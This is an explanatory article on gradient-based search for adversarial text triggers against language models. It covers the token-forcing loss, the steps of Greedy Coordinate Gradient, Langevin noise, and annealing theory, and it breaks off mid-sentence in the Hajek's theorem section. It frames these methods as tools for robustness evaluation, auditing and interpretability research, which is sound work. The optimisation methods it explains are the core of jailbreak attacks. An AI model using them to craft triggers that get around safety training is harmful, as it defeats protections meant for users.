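# Noise and annealing schedules in gradient-based search for adversarial text

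## Searching for adversarial text with gradients, and where the search gets stuck

Adversarial text is input that a search procedure has built to push a language model towards an output chosen in advance. It often looks like gibberish made of word fragments and punctuation. Most procedures make small changes to a text, score each changed version with a numerical loss, and keep the versions that score lower. Such a search tends to get stuck at a text that no small change improves, even though much better texts exist. Researchers in physics and statistics have long handled this problem by adding random noise and gradually reducing it, a method called annealing after the slow cooling of metal. Researchers have tried several ways of adapting this method to text, whose units are discrete and so cannot be shifted by small random amounts.

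Defenders and researchers run these searches as well as attackers. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which presents a software toolbox for this kind of optimisation, lists many defensive and analytical uses. Evaluators test whether safety training holds up against jailbreaks (inputs that get around it), whether a model has really lost knowledge that its developers tried to remove, and whether a defence stops instructions hidden in the documents a model reads. Developers train models on the resulting texts to make them more robust. Auditors look for memorised training data and hidden backdoors. Interpretability researchers use the same methods for harmless purposes. In *ADAPT*, for example, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for texts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. In security testing, a defence that survives a weak search may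 only look strong, because the search may have failed by getting stuck.

### Tokens, triggers and the loss

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, typically words or pieces of words, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model represents each token by a vector of real numbers called an embedding, which it looks up in a matrix with one row per token.

Gradient-based search depends on writing this lookup as a matrix multiplication. Each token gets a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the token's row, just as the lookup does. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication can be differentiated. The derivative of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, including those not currently in the text.

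The search changes only a short stretch of the input, the trigger, and leaves any text around it alone. To score a trigger $x$, it fixes a target text with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and measures how improbable the model finds that target after reading the trigger:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This is the token-forcing loss. Suppose the target "Guten Tag!" splits into three tokens, and after some trigger the model gives them probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.9, each conditional on the tokens before it. The whole greeting then has probability 0.0018, and the loss, its negative natural logarithm, is 6.32. A trigger that raises the first probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 2.41. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to produce the target.

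The loss is a proxy for the searcher's goal. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, targeted only the opening words of a compliant reply, reasoning that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. The attack success rate separately measures whether it does. A target with no meaning is cleaner for studying the search itself. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote and tested new search algorithms, uses ten random target tokens and a fifteen-token trigger. Random tokens offer no semantic shortcut, so a low loss must come from good optimisation. Good triggers should also exist, since fifteen tokens leave room for the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them.

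There are too many possible triggers to try them all. With fifteen positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{15}$, or about $3.8 \times 10^{67}$. Scoring a billion per second would take roughly $10^{41}$ times the age of the universe. Only $15 \times 31{,}999 = 479{,}985$ triggers differ from a given one in a single position, but scoring each of them means running the model on it, and a search would have to repeat this at each of its hundreds of steps.

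### Estimating a swap from the gradient

The way around this cost is to estimate the effect of each swap before measuring any of them. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the estimate for fooling text classifiers by changing single characters. Let $w_a$ be the embedding of the token now at some position, $w_b$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. If the loss is smooth, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

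$$L(\text{after the swap}) - L(\text{before}) \approx g \cdot (w_b - w_a)$$

The term $g \cdot w_a$ is the same for every replacement, so ranking the candidates requires only $g \cdot w_b$, which is the entry for token $b$ in the one-hot gradient. One forward pass and one backward pass therefore yield estimates for every swap at every position, 479,985 in the example above. Ebrahimi and colleagues took the largest estimate because they wanted to raise a classifier's loss, whereas a search that minimises the token-forcing loss takes the most negative ones.

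A Taylor expansion approximates the loss close to the current point, but swapping a token can move the embedding a long way. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the loss is $(v-1)^2$, and the current token is at $v = 0$, where the loss is 1 and the slope is $-2$. For a token at $v = 1$, the estimated change in loss is $-2$ and the true change is $-1$, so the estimate has the right sign but the wrong size. For a token at $v = 4$, the estimated change is $-8$, but the true change is $+8$. Ranking the two tokens by estimated change puts the one at $v = 4$ first because it is farther away, even though swapping it in would increase the loss.

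Real embeddings have many dimensions, so direction matters as well. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the dot product depends on both how closely a swap follows the downhill direction and how long the jump is. A jump of length 4 at a poor angle (cosine 0.3) therefore outranks a perfectly aimed jump of length 1.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, measured how accurately the gradient ranks candidate tokens. They searched for a one-token trigger for 100 steps, and every tenth step they compared the predicted order of the 64 most promising tokens with the order of their true losses. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the 640 comparisons gave 0.044. Adding a penalty for distance in embedding space raised the figure to 0.285. The test is harsh in one respect, because it covers only tokens that the gradient had already placed near the top. A ranking can be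 useless within that group and still separate it from the rest of the vocabulary.

Cardoso and colleagues' measurements on Gemma 2 2B suggest that the gradient's estimate of a swap's effect carries some information, but not enough for a search to use it without checking. Among swaps that the gradient had shortlisted, improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the largest improvements were disproportionately near the top. When they drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the ones the gradient favoured improved the objective more often.

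### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Checking is what the standard method adds. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, comes from Zou and colleagues and uses the gradient only to decide which swaps are worth measuring. *AutoPrompt* (2020), which looked for prompts that draw factual knowledge out of a model, already built a shortlist in this way, but it picked one position at a time. GCG considers every position in every step:

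1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each position of the trigger.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Draw $B$ candidates at random. Each candidate is the current trigger with one position, chosen uniformly, replaced by a token chosen uniformly from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all $B$ candidates to get their exact losses.
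5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new trigger, and start again.

Zou and colleagues used a 20-token trigger with $k = 256$, $B = 512$ and 500 steps, which comes to 256,000 exact evaluations. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, 639,980 triggers are one swap away from any given 20-token trigger, which is more than the whole run evaluates. At each step, the shortlists contain 5,120 possible swaps, any one of which has only about a one-in-ten chance of being in the batch.

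The method tolerates bad gradients because step 4 evaluates candidates exactly. An error in the gradient can waste evaluations or make the search miss a good swap, but it cannot make a bad candidate look good once the model has scored it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this to replace the true gradient with a prediction that takes less compute, leaving the rest of the step unchanged. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a method related to GCG that uses random numbers in place of the gradient performed about as well as GCG.

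In step 5, the published GCG algorithm compares the candidates only with each other, not with the current trigger. If all 512 are worse than the current trigger, it still adopts the best of them, and the loss goes up. GCG is therefore greedy but not strictly a downhill method. Some later versions also compare the candidates with the current trigger. The GCG variant in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), for example, halts and keeps the current trigger if no candidate beats it.

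### Local optima and barriers

A trigger is a local optimum if no allowed change improves it, though a better trigger exists further away. Whether a trigger is a local optimum therefore depends on which changes the search allows. The following invented losses illustrate this for a trigger of two positions and a vocabulary of three tokens.

| | Second token A | Second token B | Second token C |
|---|---|---|---|
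| **First token A** | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| **First token B** | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| **First token C** | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The best trigger is CC, with a loss of 0.5. Suppose the search is at AA, with a loss of 2.0. A single swap can reach any other cell in the same row or column, and those cells have losses of 3.0, 3.5, 2.8 and 3.2. All are worse, so AA is a local optimum under single swaps. If the search can change both tokens at once, it can go directly from AA to CC, so AA is no longer a local optimum. Language has many similar cases. For example, the words "auf Deutsch" ("in German") may work as a pair, while either word beside an unrelated one does nothing useful.

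Allowing double swaps is not a practical solution. A 15-token trigger has more than 107 billion triggers exactly two swaps away, and some local optima would still require a triple swap to escape.

With single swaps, every route from AA to CC goes uphill first. The direct route through CA climbs to 3.2, while the easiest route, a longer one through BA and BC, climbs only to 2.8. The barrier is the rise along the easiest route, which here is $2.8 - 2.0 = 0.8$. A search that accepts only swaps that don't go uphill can never cross it, so where the search ends depends on where it starts. If it always takes the best single swap, three of the nine starting cells lead to AA and the other six lead to CC.

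Accepting the least bad candidate, as GCG does, does not solve this. If GCG measures all four neighbours of AA, it moves up to BA, whose best neighbour is AA, so it alternates between the two forever. The random draw of candidates can break the cycle. If the batch drawn at BA leaves out AA, the search moves to BB or BC and from there reaches CC. The standard method therefore already contains some noise, though nobody tuned it for this purpose. GCG also revisits triggers. Li and colleagues found that in a smaller configuration, averaged over five test cases, about 6% of the evaluated triggers had come up before.

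Cardoso and colleagues come closest to measuring directly how often real searches end in local optima. They ran GCG several times from the same prompt, on 50 features selected to be mostly difficult, and compared how strongly the final texts activated the feature. The median spread between runs with identical starts was 0.20, as a fraction of the strongest activation that ordinary text produces. Starting from a prompt the model had written also led to a better result than starting from a random one in 62% of configurations. They conclude that GCG falls into different local optima depending on its path.

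Different endpoints show that the outcome depends on luck, but I do not think they show that each search reached a local optimum. A search can also stall because an improving swap is missing from the shortlist, or is on it but never drawn. Showing that an endpoint is a local optimum would require measuring every text one swap away, and with Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, a ten-token text has more than 2.5 million of those. The halting rule in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* does not establish it either, even though the vocabulary there has only two tokens, because the method proposes a swap only at positions where the gradient favours one. Noise that lets the search accept a higher loss helps it escape a local optimum, but if the shortlist is poor, better or more varied proposals are worth trying.

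### Where noise can enter

The search can add noise to the vectors that represent the trigger, to the choice of tokens to try, or to the decision to accept a new trigger.

Adding noise to the vectors requires a relaxation, in which the search temporarily uses continuous vectors instead of discrete tokens. Akar (2026) calls these vectors soft tokens in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, whose harmless test case is getting a model to answer in German. Soft tokens can be any points in embedding space, whether or not they match a vocabulary entry. Gradient descent works on them with or without a little Gaussian noise at each step, but the search must eventually round each vector to a token. PEZ, one method Akar describes, rounds to the nearest tokens at every step, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unrounded vectors. Rounding can cancel the noise entirely, because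 a small change to a vector usually leaves its nearest token the same. It can also turn a good vector into a bad token.

Noise in the choice of tokens keeps the trigger discrete throughout. GCG already has this kind of noise because it draws uniformly from the shortlist. Li and colleagues replace the uniform draw with one that favours higher-ranked tokens, and a temperature sets how strongly. More randomness in the draw makes the candidates more varied, but it does not by itself make the search accept a higher loss, because each step still takes the candidate with the lowest loss in the batch.

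Adding noise to the acceptance of a new trigger addresses the barrier directly, because the search sometimes moves to a candidate with a higher loss. A temperature sets how likely this is, and at zero the search never accepts a higher loss. A cruder version waits until progress has stopped and then randomizes part of the trigger regardless of the loss. When the agents in *Claudini* wrote their own algorithms, most of the gains came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and the few new ideas were mostly escape mechanisms like this one.

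## How added Gaussian noise carries a gradient method over a barrier

The theory of noisy search is simplest for a point $x$ that can move continuously, such as a soft token, over a smooth loss $U(x)$. Gradient descent moves the point a short way downhill at every step. Langevin dynamics adds a random kick to each move:

$$x' = x - h\,\nabla U(x) + \sqrt{2hT}\,z$$

Here $h$ is the step size (or learning rate), $T$ is the temperature, and $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn afresh at each step. At $T = 0$ there is no noise, and the update is ordinary gradient descent. The variances of independent noise terms add, so $n$ steps contribute a variance of $2T \times nh$ in each coordinate. Because of the square root, the total noise over a given elapsed time $nh$ depends on the temperature but not on the step size.

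The double well $U(x) = (x^2 - 1)^2$ is a convenient test case. The loss is 0 at its two minima, $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, and 1 at the hump between them, $x = 0$, so the barrier height is 1. Gradient descent that starts to the right of the hump ends at $x = 1$ and stays there.

With $h = 0.01$ and $T = 0.5$, the kicks have a standard deviation of 0.1. At $x = 0.8$ the slope is about $-1.15$, so the gradient moves the point only 0.0115 towards the minimum, about a ninth of a typical kick. The gradient still matters over many steps, because its small moves all point the same way while the kicks mostly cancel. The search crosses the hump only after an unusual run of kicks that mostly point uphill.

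### Why the search settles into the Gibbs distribution

Imagine a very large number of independent copies of the search in one dimension, and let $\rho(x)$ be their density at $x$. In the limit of small steps, two flows carry copies past any point. The gradient produces a flow of $-\rho\,U'$, towards lower loss. The noise produces a flow of $-T\rho'$, from crowded places to empty ones. The density stops changing when the two cancel everywhere:

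$$-\rho\,U' - T\rho' = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d}{dx}\log\rho = -\frac{U'}{T} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho(x) \propto e^{-U(x)/T}$$

This is the Gibbs distribution. In the double well at $T = 0.5$, the density on top of the hump is $e^{-2}$ times the density at the bottom of a well, or about 14%. At $T = 0.1$, the ratio is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

The calculation shows that once the copies follow the Gibbs distribution, they continue to follow it. Vempala and Wibisono (2019) give the argument that they do reach it in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*. The argument tracks the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Under the continuous-time dynamics, the divergence of the copies' distribution from the Gibbs distribution falls as long as the two differ. The rate depends on the loss, and barriers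 can make the decrease extremely slow.

The argument requires the loss to rise fast enough far from the origin. Otherwise the Gibbs formula has an infinite total and the copies spread out indefinitely. A language model's loss is not guaranteed to rise this way as embedding vectors grow very long. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, note that a penalty on the vector's squared length, known as weight decay, can produce this rise.

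Real runs also take finite steps, which shifts the limit. Vempala and Wibisono work this out for a Gaussian target, which corresponds to a bowl-shaped loss. For $U = ax^2/2$, the Gibbs distribution has variance $T/a$, but the update with step size $h$ settles at

$$\frac{T}{a\,(1 - ha/2)}$$

The double well has curvature $a = 8$ near the bottom of each well, so a step size of 0.01 makes the variance about 4% too large, and a step size of 0.125 doubles it. At 0.25 or above, the update never settles in a quadratic bowl with this curvature.

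### From noise on the gradient to a temperature

Many implementations add noise to the gradient and let the optimiser multiply the sum by the learning rate. If the added noise has standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate, the update is

$$x' = x - h\,(\nabla U(x) + s z)$$

and the kick has standard deviation $hs$. Setting this equal to $\sqrt{2hT}$ gives the temperature:

$$hs = \sqrt{2hT} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = \frac{h s^2}{2}$$

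With $h = 0.01$ and $s = 10$, the temperature is 0.5. If the learning rate falls to 0.001 while $s$ stays at 10, the temperature falls to 0.05. A learning-rate schedule is therefore also an annealing schedule whenever the gradient noise stays constant in size. To hold the temperature constant, the noise has to grow as the learning rate falls, following $s = \sqrt{2T/h}$.

The learning rate's effect on temperature depends on where the program adds the noise. If it adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ directly to the vector after the gradient step, then $T = \sigma^2/(2h)$, and lowering the learning rate $h$ raises the temperature. With $\sigma = 0.1$, cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the temperature from 0.5 to 5, because the noise stays the same size while the step for a given gradient becomes a tenth as large.

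*Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) describes an early use of decreasing gradient noise in training neural networks. The noise variance at step $t$ is $\eta/(1+t)^{0.55}$, where $\eta$ sets the starting level, and this schedule worked better than fixed noise in the paper's experiments. At a constant learning rate, the implied temperature falls by a factor of about 45 over the first 1,000 steps. If the learning rate also falls, the temperature falls faster than the noise variance.

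Network training has some gradient noise even when none is added, because each step estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data. A search for a trigger on one fixed prompt and one fixed target has no such sampling noise. Its loss is a single term, so recomputing the gradient at the same point gives the same result, apart from rounding errors. In Raginsky and colleagues' analysis, a minibatch of $\ell$ examples has a relative noise level of $1/\ell$, and the full gradient has a noise level of zero. Evidence that gradient noise helps to train networks therefore does not apply to this kind of search unless the search adds its own noise.

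A search for a trigger that has to work on many prompts can use minibatches, but their noise is a poor substitute for added Gaussian noise. Its size varies from point to point, and in general it does not lead to the Gibbs distribution. It can even vanish at a local optimum. For example, if one prompt has loss $x^2$ near $x = 0$ and another has loss $3x^2$, both gradients are zero at $x = 0$, so the search stays there whichever prompt it draws, even if a much better trigger exists elsewhere. Injected noise has the same strength at that point as anywhere else.

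### What Adam does to the noise

The conversion $T = hs^2/2$ holds for plain gradient descent. Much gradient-based work instead uses the Adam optimiser, which gives each coordinate its own step size. Adam keeps running averages $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of the squared gradient, and moves each coordinate by about $-h\,m/\sqrt{v}$. If a coordinate's gradient is steady, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is close to 1 or $-1$, so the coordinate moves by about $h$ whatever the gradient's size.

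Noise on the gradient inflates $v$. Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023), in *DP-AdamBC*, analysed this for differentially private training, where developers add Gaussian noise to hide the influence of any single training example. The noise averages out of $m$, but its square does not average out of $v$. For a steady gradient $g$ and noise of standard deviation $s$, $v$ is about $g^2 + s^2$, and the average move becomes

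$$-h\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2 + s^2}}$$

When the noise is much larger than the gradient, Adam's denominator is almost constant, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of $h/s$. Tang and colleagues compared private Adam with gradient descent matched to it in this way on a text classification task, and the two training-loss curves were almost identical.

Putting the effective learning rate $h/s$ into the conversion gives

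$$T \approx \frac{h}{s}\cdot\frac{s^2}{2} = \frac{hs}{2}$$

The same values of $h$ and $s$ can give quite different temperatures under different optimisers. With $h = 0.01$ and $s = 10$, Adam runs at a temperature of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for plain gradient descent. Adam divides out any increase in the noise, so doubling the noise leaves the random movement the same size and halves the pull of the gradient. The temperature therefore doubles, whereas under plain gradient descent it would quadruple.

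*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion in a different way. Near convergence, noise affects Adam much as it affects SignSGD, a method that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. More noise slows SignSGD's convergence, but even noise of infinite variance does little lasting damage, whereas it makes ordinary stochastic gradient descent diverge. This robustness is useful in training but is a drawback in a search that relies on occasional large random steps to cross a barrier.

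Another problem is that gradients can differ in size across coordinates, so some are well above the noise and others well below it. If the optimiser rescales coordinate $i$ by a factor $G_i$, noise that passes through the rescaling reaches that coordinate with standard deviation $hG_i s$. The coordinate's effective learning rate is $hG_i$, so its temperature is $hG_i s^2/2$. If the factors of two coordinates differ tenfold, so do their temperatures, and no single Gibbs distribution describes the search.

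The remedy is to add the noise after the rescaling, with variance $2hTG_i$, which gives every coordinate the temperature $T$. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, do this with the rescaling from RMSprop, which is similar to Adam but lacks the running average $m$. Their update also includes a term that corrects for how the rescaling varies with position. With this correction, the limit is the same Gibbs distribution as without rescaling, according to *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026). *Langevin algorithms for Markovian Neural Networks and Deep Stochastic control* (2022) builds Langevin versions of Adam and two other optimisers with noise scaled in this way, but omits the correction.

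*On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* (2024) shows that without the correction, the search settles into the Gibbs density divided by the rescaling factor. The factor is largest where gradients are small, so the search spends too little time around the minima. *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants* cites a result that the correction is negligible for RMSprop if the average of squared gradients covers many steps, because such an average hardly reacts to the point's current position. But when a search stays in one well for thousands of steps, even a slow average has time to adapt to that well, so this result is least reassuring for a search that is stuck.

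*Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts* (2020) instead gives every coordinate equal noise and adds Adam's direction to the ordinary gradient. *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* points out that this method turns into Adam when Adam's direction has a heavy weight and the step is small.

### Saddle points and small bumps

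Noise can move a search off saddle points, smooth out small bumps and carry the search over barriers. These effects need very different amounts of noise, but people who say that noise "helps a search escape" often don't distinguish between them.

A saddle point is a place where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Adding a second coordinate to the double well, with loss $(x^2-1)^2 + y^2$, turns the top of the hump into a saddle at $(0, 0)$. Gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves, although nothing blocks its way. The smallest kick along $x$ is enough, because the slope then carries the point further and further from the top. Near the saddle the variance of $x$ after time $t$ is $\frac{T}{4}(e^{8t} - 1)$, and the typical displacement reaches 0.5 when

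$$t = \tfrac{1}{8}\ln\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{T}\right)$$

Leaving the saddle takes 0.14 time units at $T = 0.5$, 0.38 at $T = 0.05$, and only 1.7 at $T = 10^{-6}$. Almost any amount of noise is enough, so if a little noise frees a stalled search, the search may simply have stalled at a saddle.

The effect of smoothing on an obstacle depends on the obstacle's width. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, consider the point the search reaches after the gradient move but before the kick. The kick displaces this point at random, and the search computes its next gradient there. On average, that gradient is the gradient of a blurred loss, in which each value is an average of $U$ over the region the kick can reach. The search therefore approximately descends the blurred loss, where narrow dips have disappeared.

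In the double well, noise can erase a small ripple while leaving the barrier almost unchanged. Suppose we add the ripple $0.05\cos(40x)$. Its slope reaches 2, while the double well's own slope between the two minima never exceeds 1.54, so plain gradient descent gets caught in a dip almost wherever it starts between them. With $h = 0.01$ and $s = 10$, each kick has a standard deviation of $\sigma = hs = 0.1$. Averaging over such kicks multiplies the ripple by $e^{-40^2\sigma^2/2} = e^{-8}$, which leaves 0.03% of it, but lowers the barrier only from 1 to $(1 - 3\sigma^2)^2 \approx 0.94$.

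Stronger blurring would also remove the barrier, but not usefully, because once $\sigma$ reaches 0.58, the blurred double well has a single minimum at $x = 0$, where the original hump was. Kleinberg and colleagues' guarantee excludes such cases by assuming that the gradient of the blurred loss points, on average, towards the desired solution from everywhere in the region. Under that assumption, the search comes close to the solution and stays there with probability at least one half.

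Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a spiky one-dimensional function whose best point is near 0, using 100 random starts for each noise level. Without noise, the runs end in local minima all over the range, and a little noise still leaves some in bad minima. A moderate amount brings most runs to between $-1.5$ and 1.5, while too much turns the search into a random walk. Restarting from inside that interval with less noise, then again with even less, brings the runs close to 0. They also found that image classifiers meet a version of their assumption during training, since gradients near the path of training pointed towards the final solution. Those networks have around a million adjustable weights, so the finding isn't evidence about the loss of a short trigger.

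Smoothing is also an effect of finite steps. If the step size $h$ shrinks while the temperature stays fixed, each noise kick shrinks with $\sqrt{h}$ and the smoothing vanishes. The Gibbs distribution remains, and the search can still cross the barrier through many small kicks.

### How long it takes to cross a barrier

The Eyring-Kramers law gives the average time for such a crossing when the temperature is low compared with the barrier. As Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, recounts, van 't Hoff and Arrhenius proposed the exponential part for chemical reactions in the nineteenth century, but mathematicians fully proved the formula, including the factor in front, only in 2004. In one dimension, for a search that starts at a minimum $x^*$ and has to pass over a hump at $z^*$, the law is

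$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{U''(x^*)\,|U''(z^*)|}}\; e^{(U(z^*) - U(x^*))/T}$$

The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height because the search usually fails many times first. In a failed attempt, the search climbs part of the way, the noise stops pushing it uphill, and it slides back to the bottom, where it starts again with no progress saved. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of roughly $e^{-\text{barrier}/T}$, so the search needs roughly $e^{\text{barrier}/T}$ attempts on average.

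For the double well, the curvature is 8 at the minima and $-4$ at the hump, so the factor in front of the exponential is $2\pi/\sqrt{32} = 1.11$. The barrier height is 1, so the average crossing time is $1.11\,e^{1/T}$. That gives about 8.2 time units at $T = 0.5$, about 24,000 at $T = 0.1$ and about $5 \times 10^8$ at $T = 0.05$. The formula is only approximate at $T = 0.5$, where Berglund's exact integral for one dimension gives 10.3. At $T = 0.1$ the two differ by about 4%.

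One time unit is $1/h$ steps. At $T = 0.5$ and $h = 0.01$, a crossing takes around 1,000 steps. Cutting the learning rate to 0.001 with the gradient noise fixed at $s = 10$ lowers the temperature to 0.05 and makes each step cover less time. A crossing then takes about $5 \times 10^{11}$ steps. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam at the original learning rate has the same effect, because Adam's effective learning rate is then also 0.001.

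At low temperature, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, so a search that has already waited a long time is no closer to escaping. A search of 500 steps, the length of the original GCG runs, covers 5 time units at $h = 0.01$. Its chance of crossing the barrier in that time is roughly 40% at $T = 0.5$, 1 in 5,000 at $T = 0.1$ and 1 in 100 million at $T = 0.05$.

In more than one dimension the exponential stays the same, but the factor in front depends on how wide the pass is compared with the well. Suppose that in each of 20 additional directions the loss curves a quarter as much at the pass as at the minimum. Each direction then halves the crossing time, and together they shorten it by a factor of about a million, from $5 \times 10^8$ to about 500 at $T = 0.05$. A narrow pass lengthens the crossing time in the same way. The one-dimensional numbers therefore show how sharply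 the crossing time depends on temperature, but they can't be used to predict that time for a trigger with thousands of coordinates. *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) extends the law to dynamics with momentum, which changes the factor in front but not the ratio of barrier to temperature in the exponent.

With more than two wells, the average search time can be misleading. Berglund describes a search that starts in a shallow well next to the best one and nearly always falls into the best one. Rarely, it falls into a third well deep enough to hold it for a very long time. If that happens once in a thousand runs and takes a million time units, it adds 1,000 time units to the average, even though the typical run finishes quickly.

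### Favouring the better well

Crossing the barrier is useful only if the search then tends to stay on the better side. In the symmetric double well, neither side is better. Lowering the left-hand minimum by 0.2, with the curvatures unchanged, raises the barrier from the left to 1.2 and leaves it at 1 from the right. Under the Gibbs distribution, the search then spends $e^{0.2/T}$ times as long in the deeper well as in the shallower one.

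| Temperature | Average time to leave the shallower well | Steps at $h = 0.01$ | Time in deeper well relative to shallower | Share of time in deeper well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 800 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 24,000 | 2.4 million | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | $5 \times 10^8$ | 54 billion | 55 | 98% |

At $T = 0.5$ the search crosses easily in both directions, and it ends the run in the deeper well only slightly more than half the time. At $T = 0.05$ it would almost always be in the deeper well eventually, but only after far longer than any real run lasts. Until then its position depends mainly on where it started.

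The time spent in each well also depends on its width. If the deeper well curves four times as sharply as the shallower one, it is half as wide, and all three ratios halve. At $T = 0.5$ the search then spends 57% of its time in the shallower well. It spends more time in the deeper well only at lower temperatures.

Inside the right well, noise keeps the loss above its minimum. In a bowl-shaped well, each coordinate adds $T/2$ to the average loss, and Raginsky and colleagues prove a more general bound that also grows with the number of coordinates. Twenty soft tokens with 4,096 numbers each have 81,920 coordinates. If the loss curved upwards in all of them, the average excess at $T = 0.05$ would be about 2,000, and keeping it below 0.1 would require a temperature of about two millionths. Real losses are probably flat in many directions, which reduces the excess. Since the search has no barrier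 left to cross, a short descent without noise removes the excess.

Choosing between wells is harder, because a lower temperature strengthens the bias toward the deeper well but also lengthens the wait to reach it. Raginsky and colleagues note that when a loss has several local minima, the time to settle into the Gibbs distribution unavoidably grows exponentially with $1/T$. In the double well, no fixed temperature gives both a crossing within 1,000 steps and a strong bias toward the deeper side. A schedule has to start warm enough to cross the barrier, then cool slowly enough for the growing bias to take effect before crossings stop.

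## Why the noise is lowered, and how slowly theory says it must be

Simulated annealing is the standard method for searching with a falling temperature. Its inventors designed it for discrete problems, so it applies to tokens without any relaxation. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, used it to partition electronic systems and to place and wire their components. They also tested it on the travelling-salesman problem, finding short round trips through up to several thousand cities. Černý arrived at the same idea independently.

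Lowering the noise is analogous to cooling heated metal. Slow cooling gives the atoms time to settle into a regular crystal with very low energy, whereas sudden cooling freezes defects in place. In a search for adversarial text, the loss corresponds to the energy and a local optimum to a defect.

### The Metropolis rule

The method needs only losses, not gradients. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a neighbour of the current trigger at random, for example a trigger that differs in one token.
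2. If its loss is no higher than the current loss, move there.
3. If its loss is higher by $\Delta$, move there with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, and otherwise stay.
4. Lower $T$ according to the annealing schedule.

The first three steps are the Metropolis rule, which Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953 for simulating physical systems at a fixed temperature. In the grid of nine invented losses, moving from AA to BA raises the loss by 0.8. Once the search proposes that move, it has about a 20% chance of accepting it at $T = 0.5$ and about a 1 in 3,000 chance at $T = 0.1$.

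At a fixed temperature, the rule leads to the same Gibbs distribution as Langevin dynamics. Suppose trigger $b$ has a loss higher than trigger $a$ by $\Delta$, and the search proposes each from the other with the same probability $q$. Under the Gibbs distribution, their probabilities satisfy $p_b = p_a \, e^{-\Delta/T}$. A move from $a$ to $b$ then has probability $p_a \, q \, e^{-\Delta/T}$, which equals the probability $p_b \, q$ of a move from $b$ to $a$. Moves between every pair of triggers therefore balance, so the distribution doesn't change.

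This argument relies on symmetric proposals, such as single-token swaps drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Swaps drawn from a gradient shortlist are usually not symmetric, because the swap that would undo a move may be missing from the next shortlist.

As with Langevin dynamics, a search at a fixed low temperature favours the global optima but can take far too long to settle. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) gives this as the reason for lowering the temperature over time.

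### Hajek's theorem

Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, worked out exactly how slow the cooling has to be. The depth of a local optimum is the height of the barrier between it and something better. Let $d$ be the greatest depth of any local optimum that is not a global one. With the schedule

$$T_k = \frac{c}{\log(1+k)}$$

the search converges in probability to the global optima if and only if $c \ge d$. Convergence in probability means that the chance of the search being at a global optimum at step $k$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

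The theorem applies to a finite set of triggers in which allowed moves connect every trigger to every other. It also needs some form of reversibility, and single-token swaps provide it because another swap can always undo them. For any schedule that never rises, the condition is that $T_k$ tends to zero and

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} e^{-d/T_k} = \infty$$

Each term is roughly the chance of climbing a barrier of height $d$ at step $k$, so the condition means that the expected number of climbs out of the deepest trap is infinite. Geman and Geman had already proved in 1984 that sufficiently slow logarithmic cooling is enough, by showing that the search then stays close to the Gibbs distribution. Their condition was less sharp than Hajek's, which is both necessary and sufficient.

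A small example shows the threshold at work. Three triggers stand in a row, with losses 1, 3 and 0, and the search can move only between neighbours. The first trigger is a local optimum of depth 2, so $c$ must be at least 2. With $c = 2$, the chance of accepting the climb from the first trigger at step $k$ is

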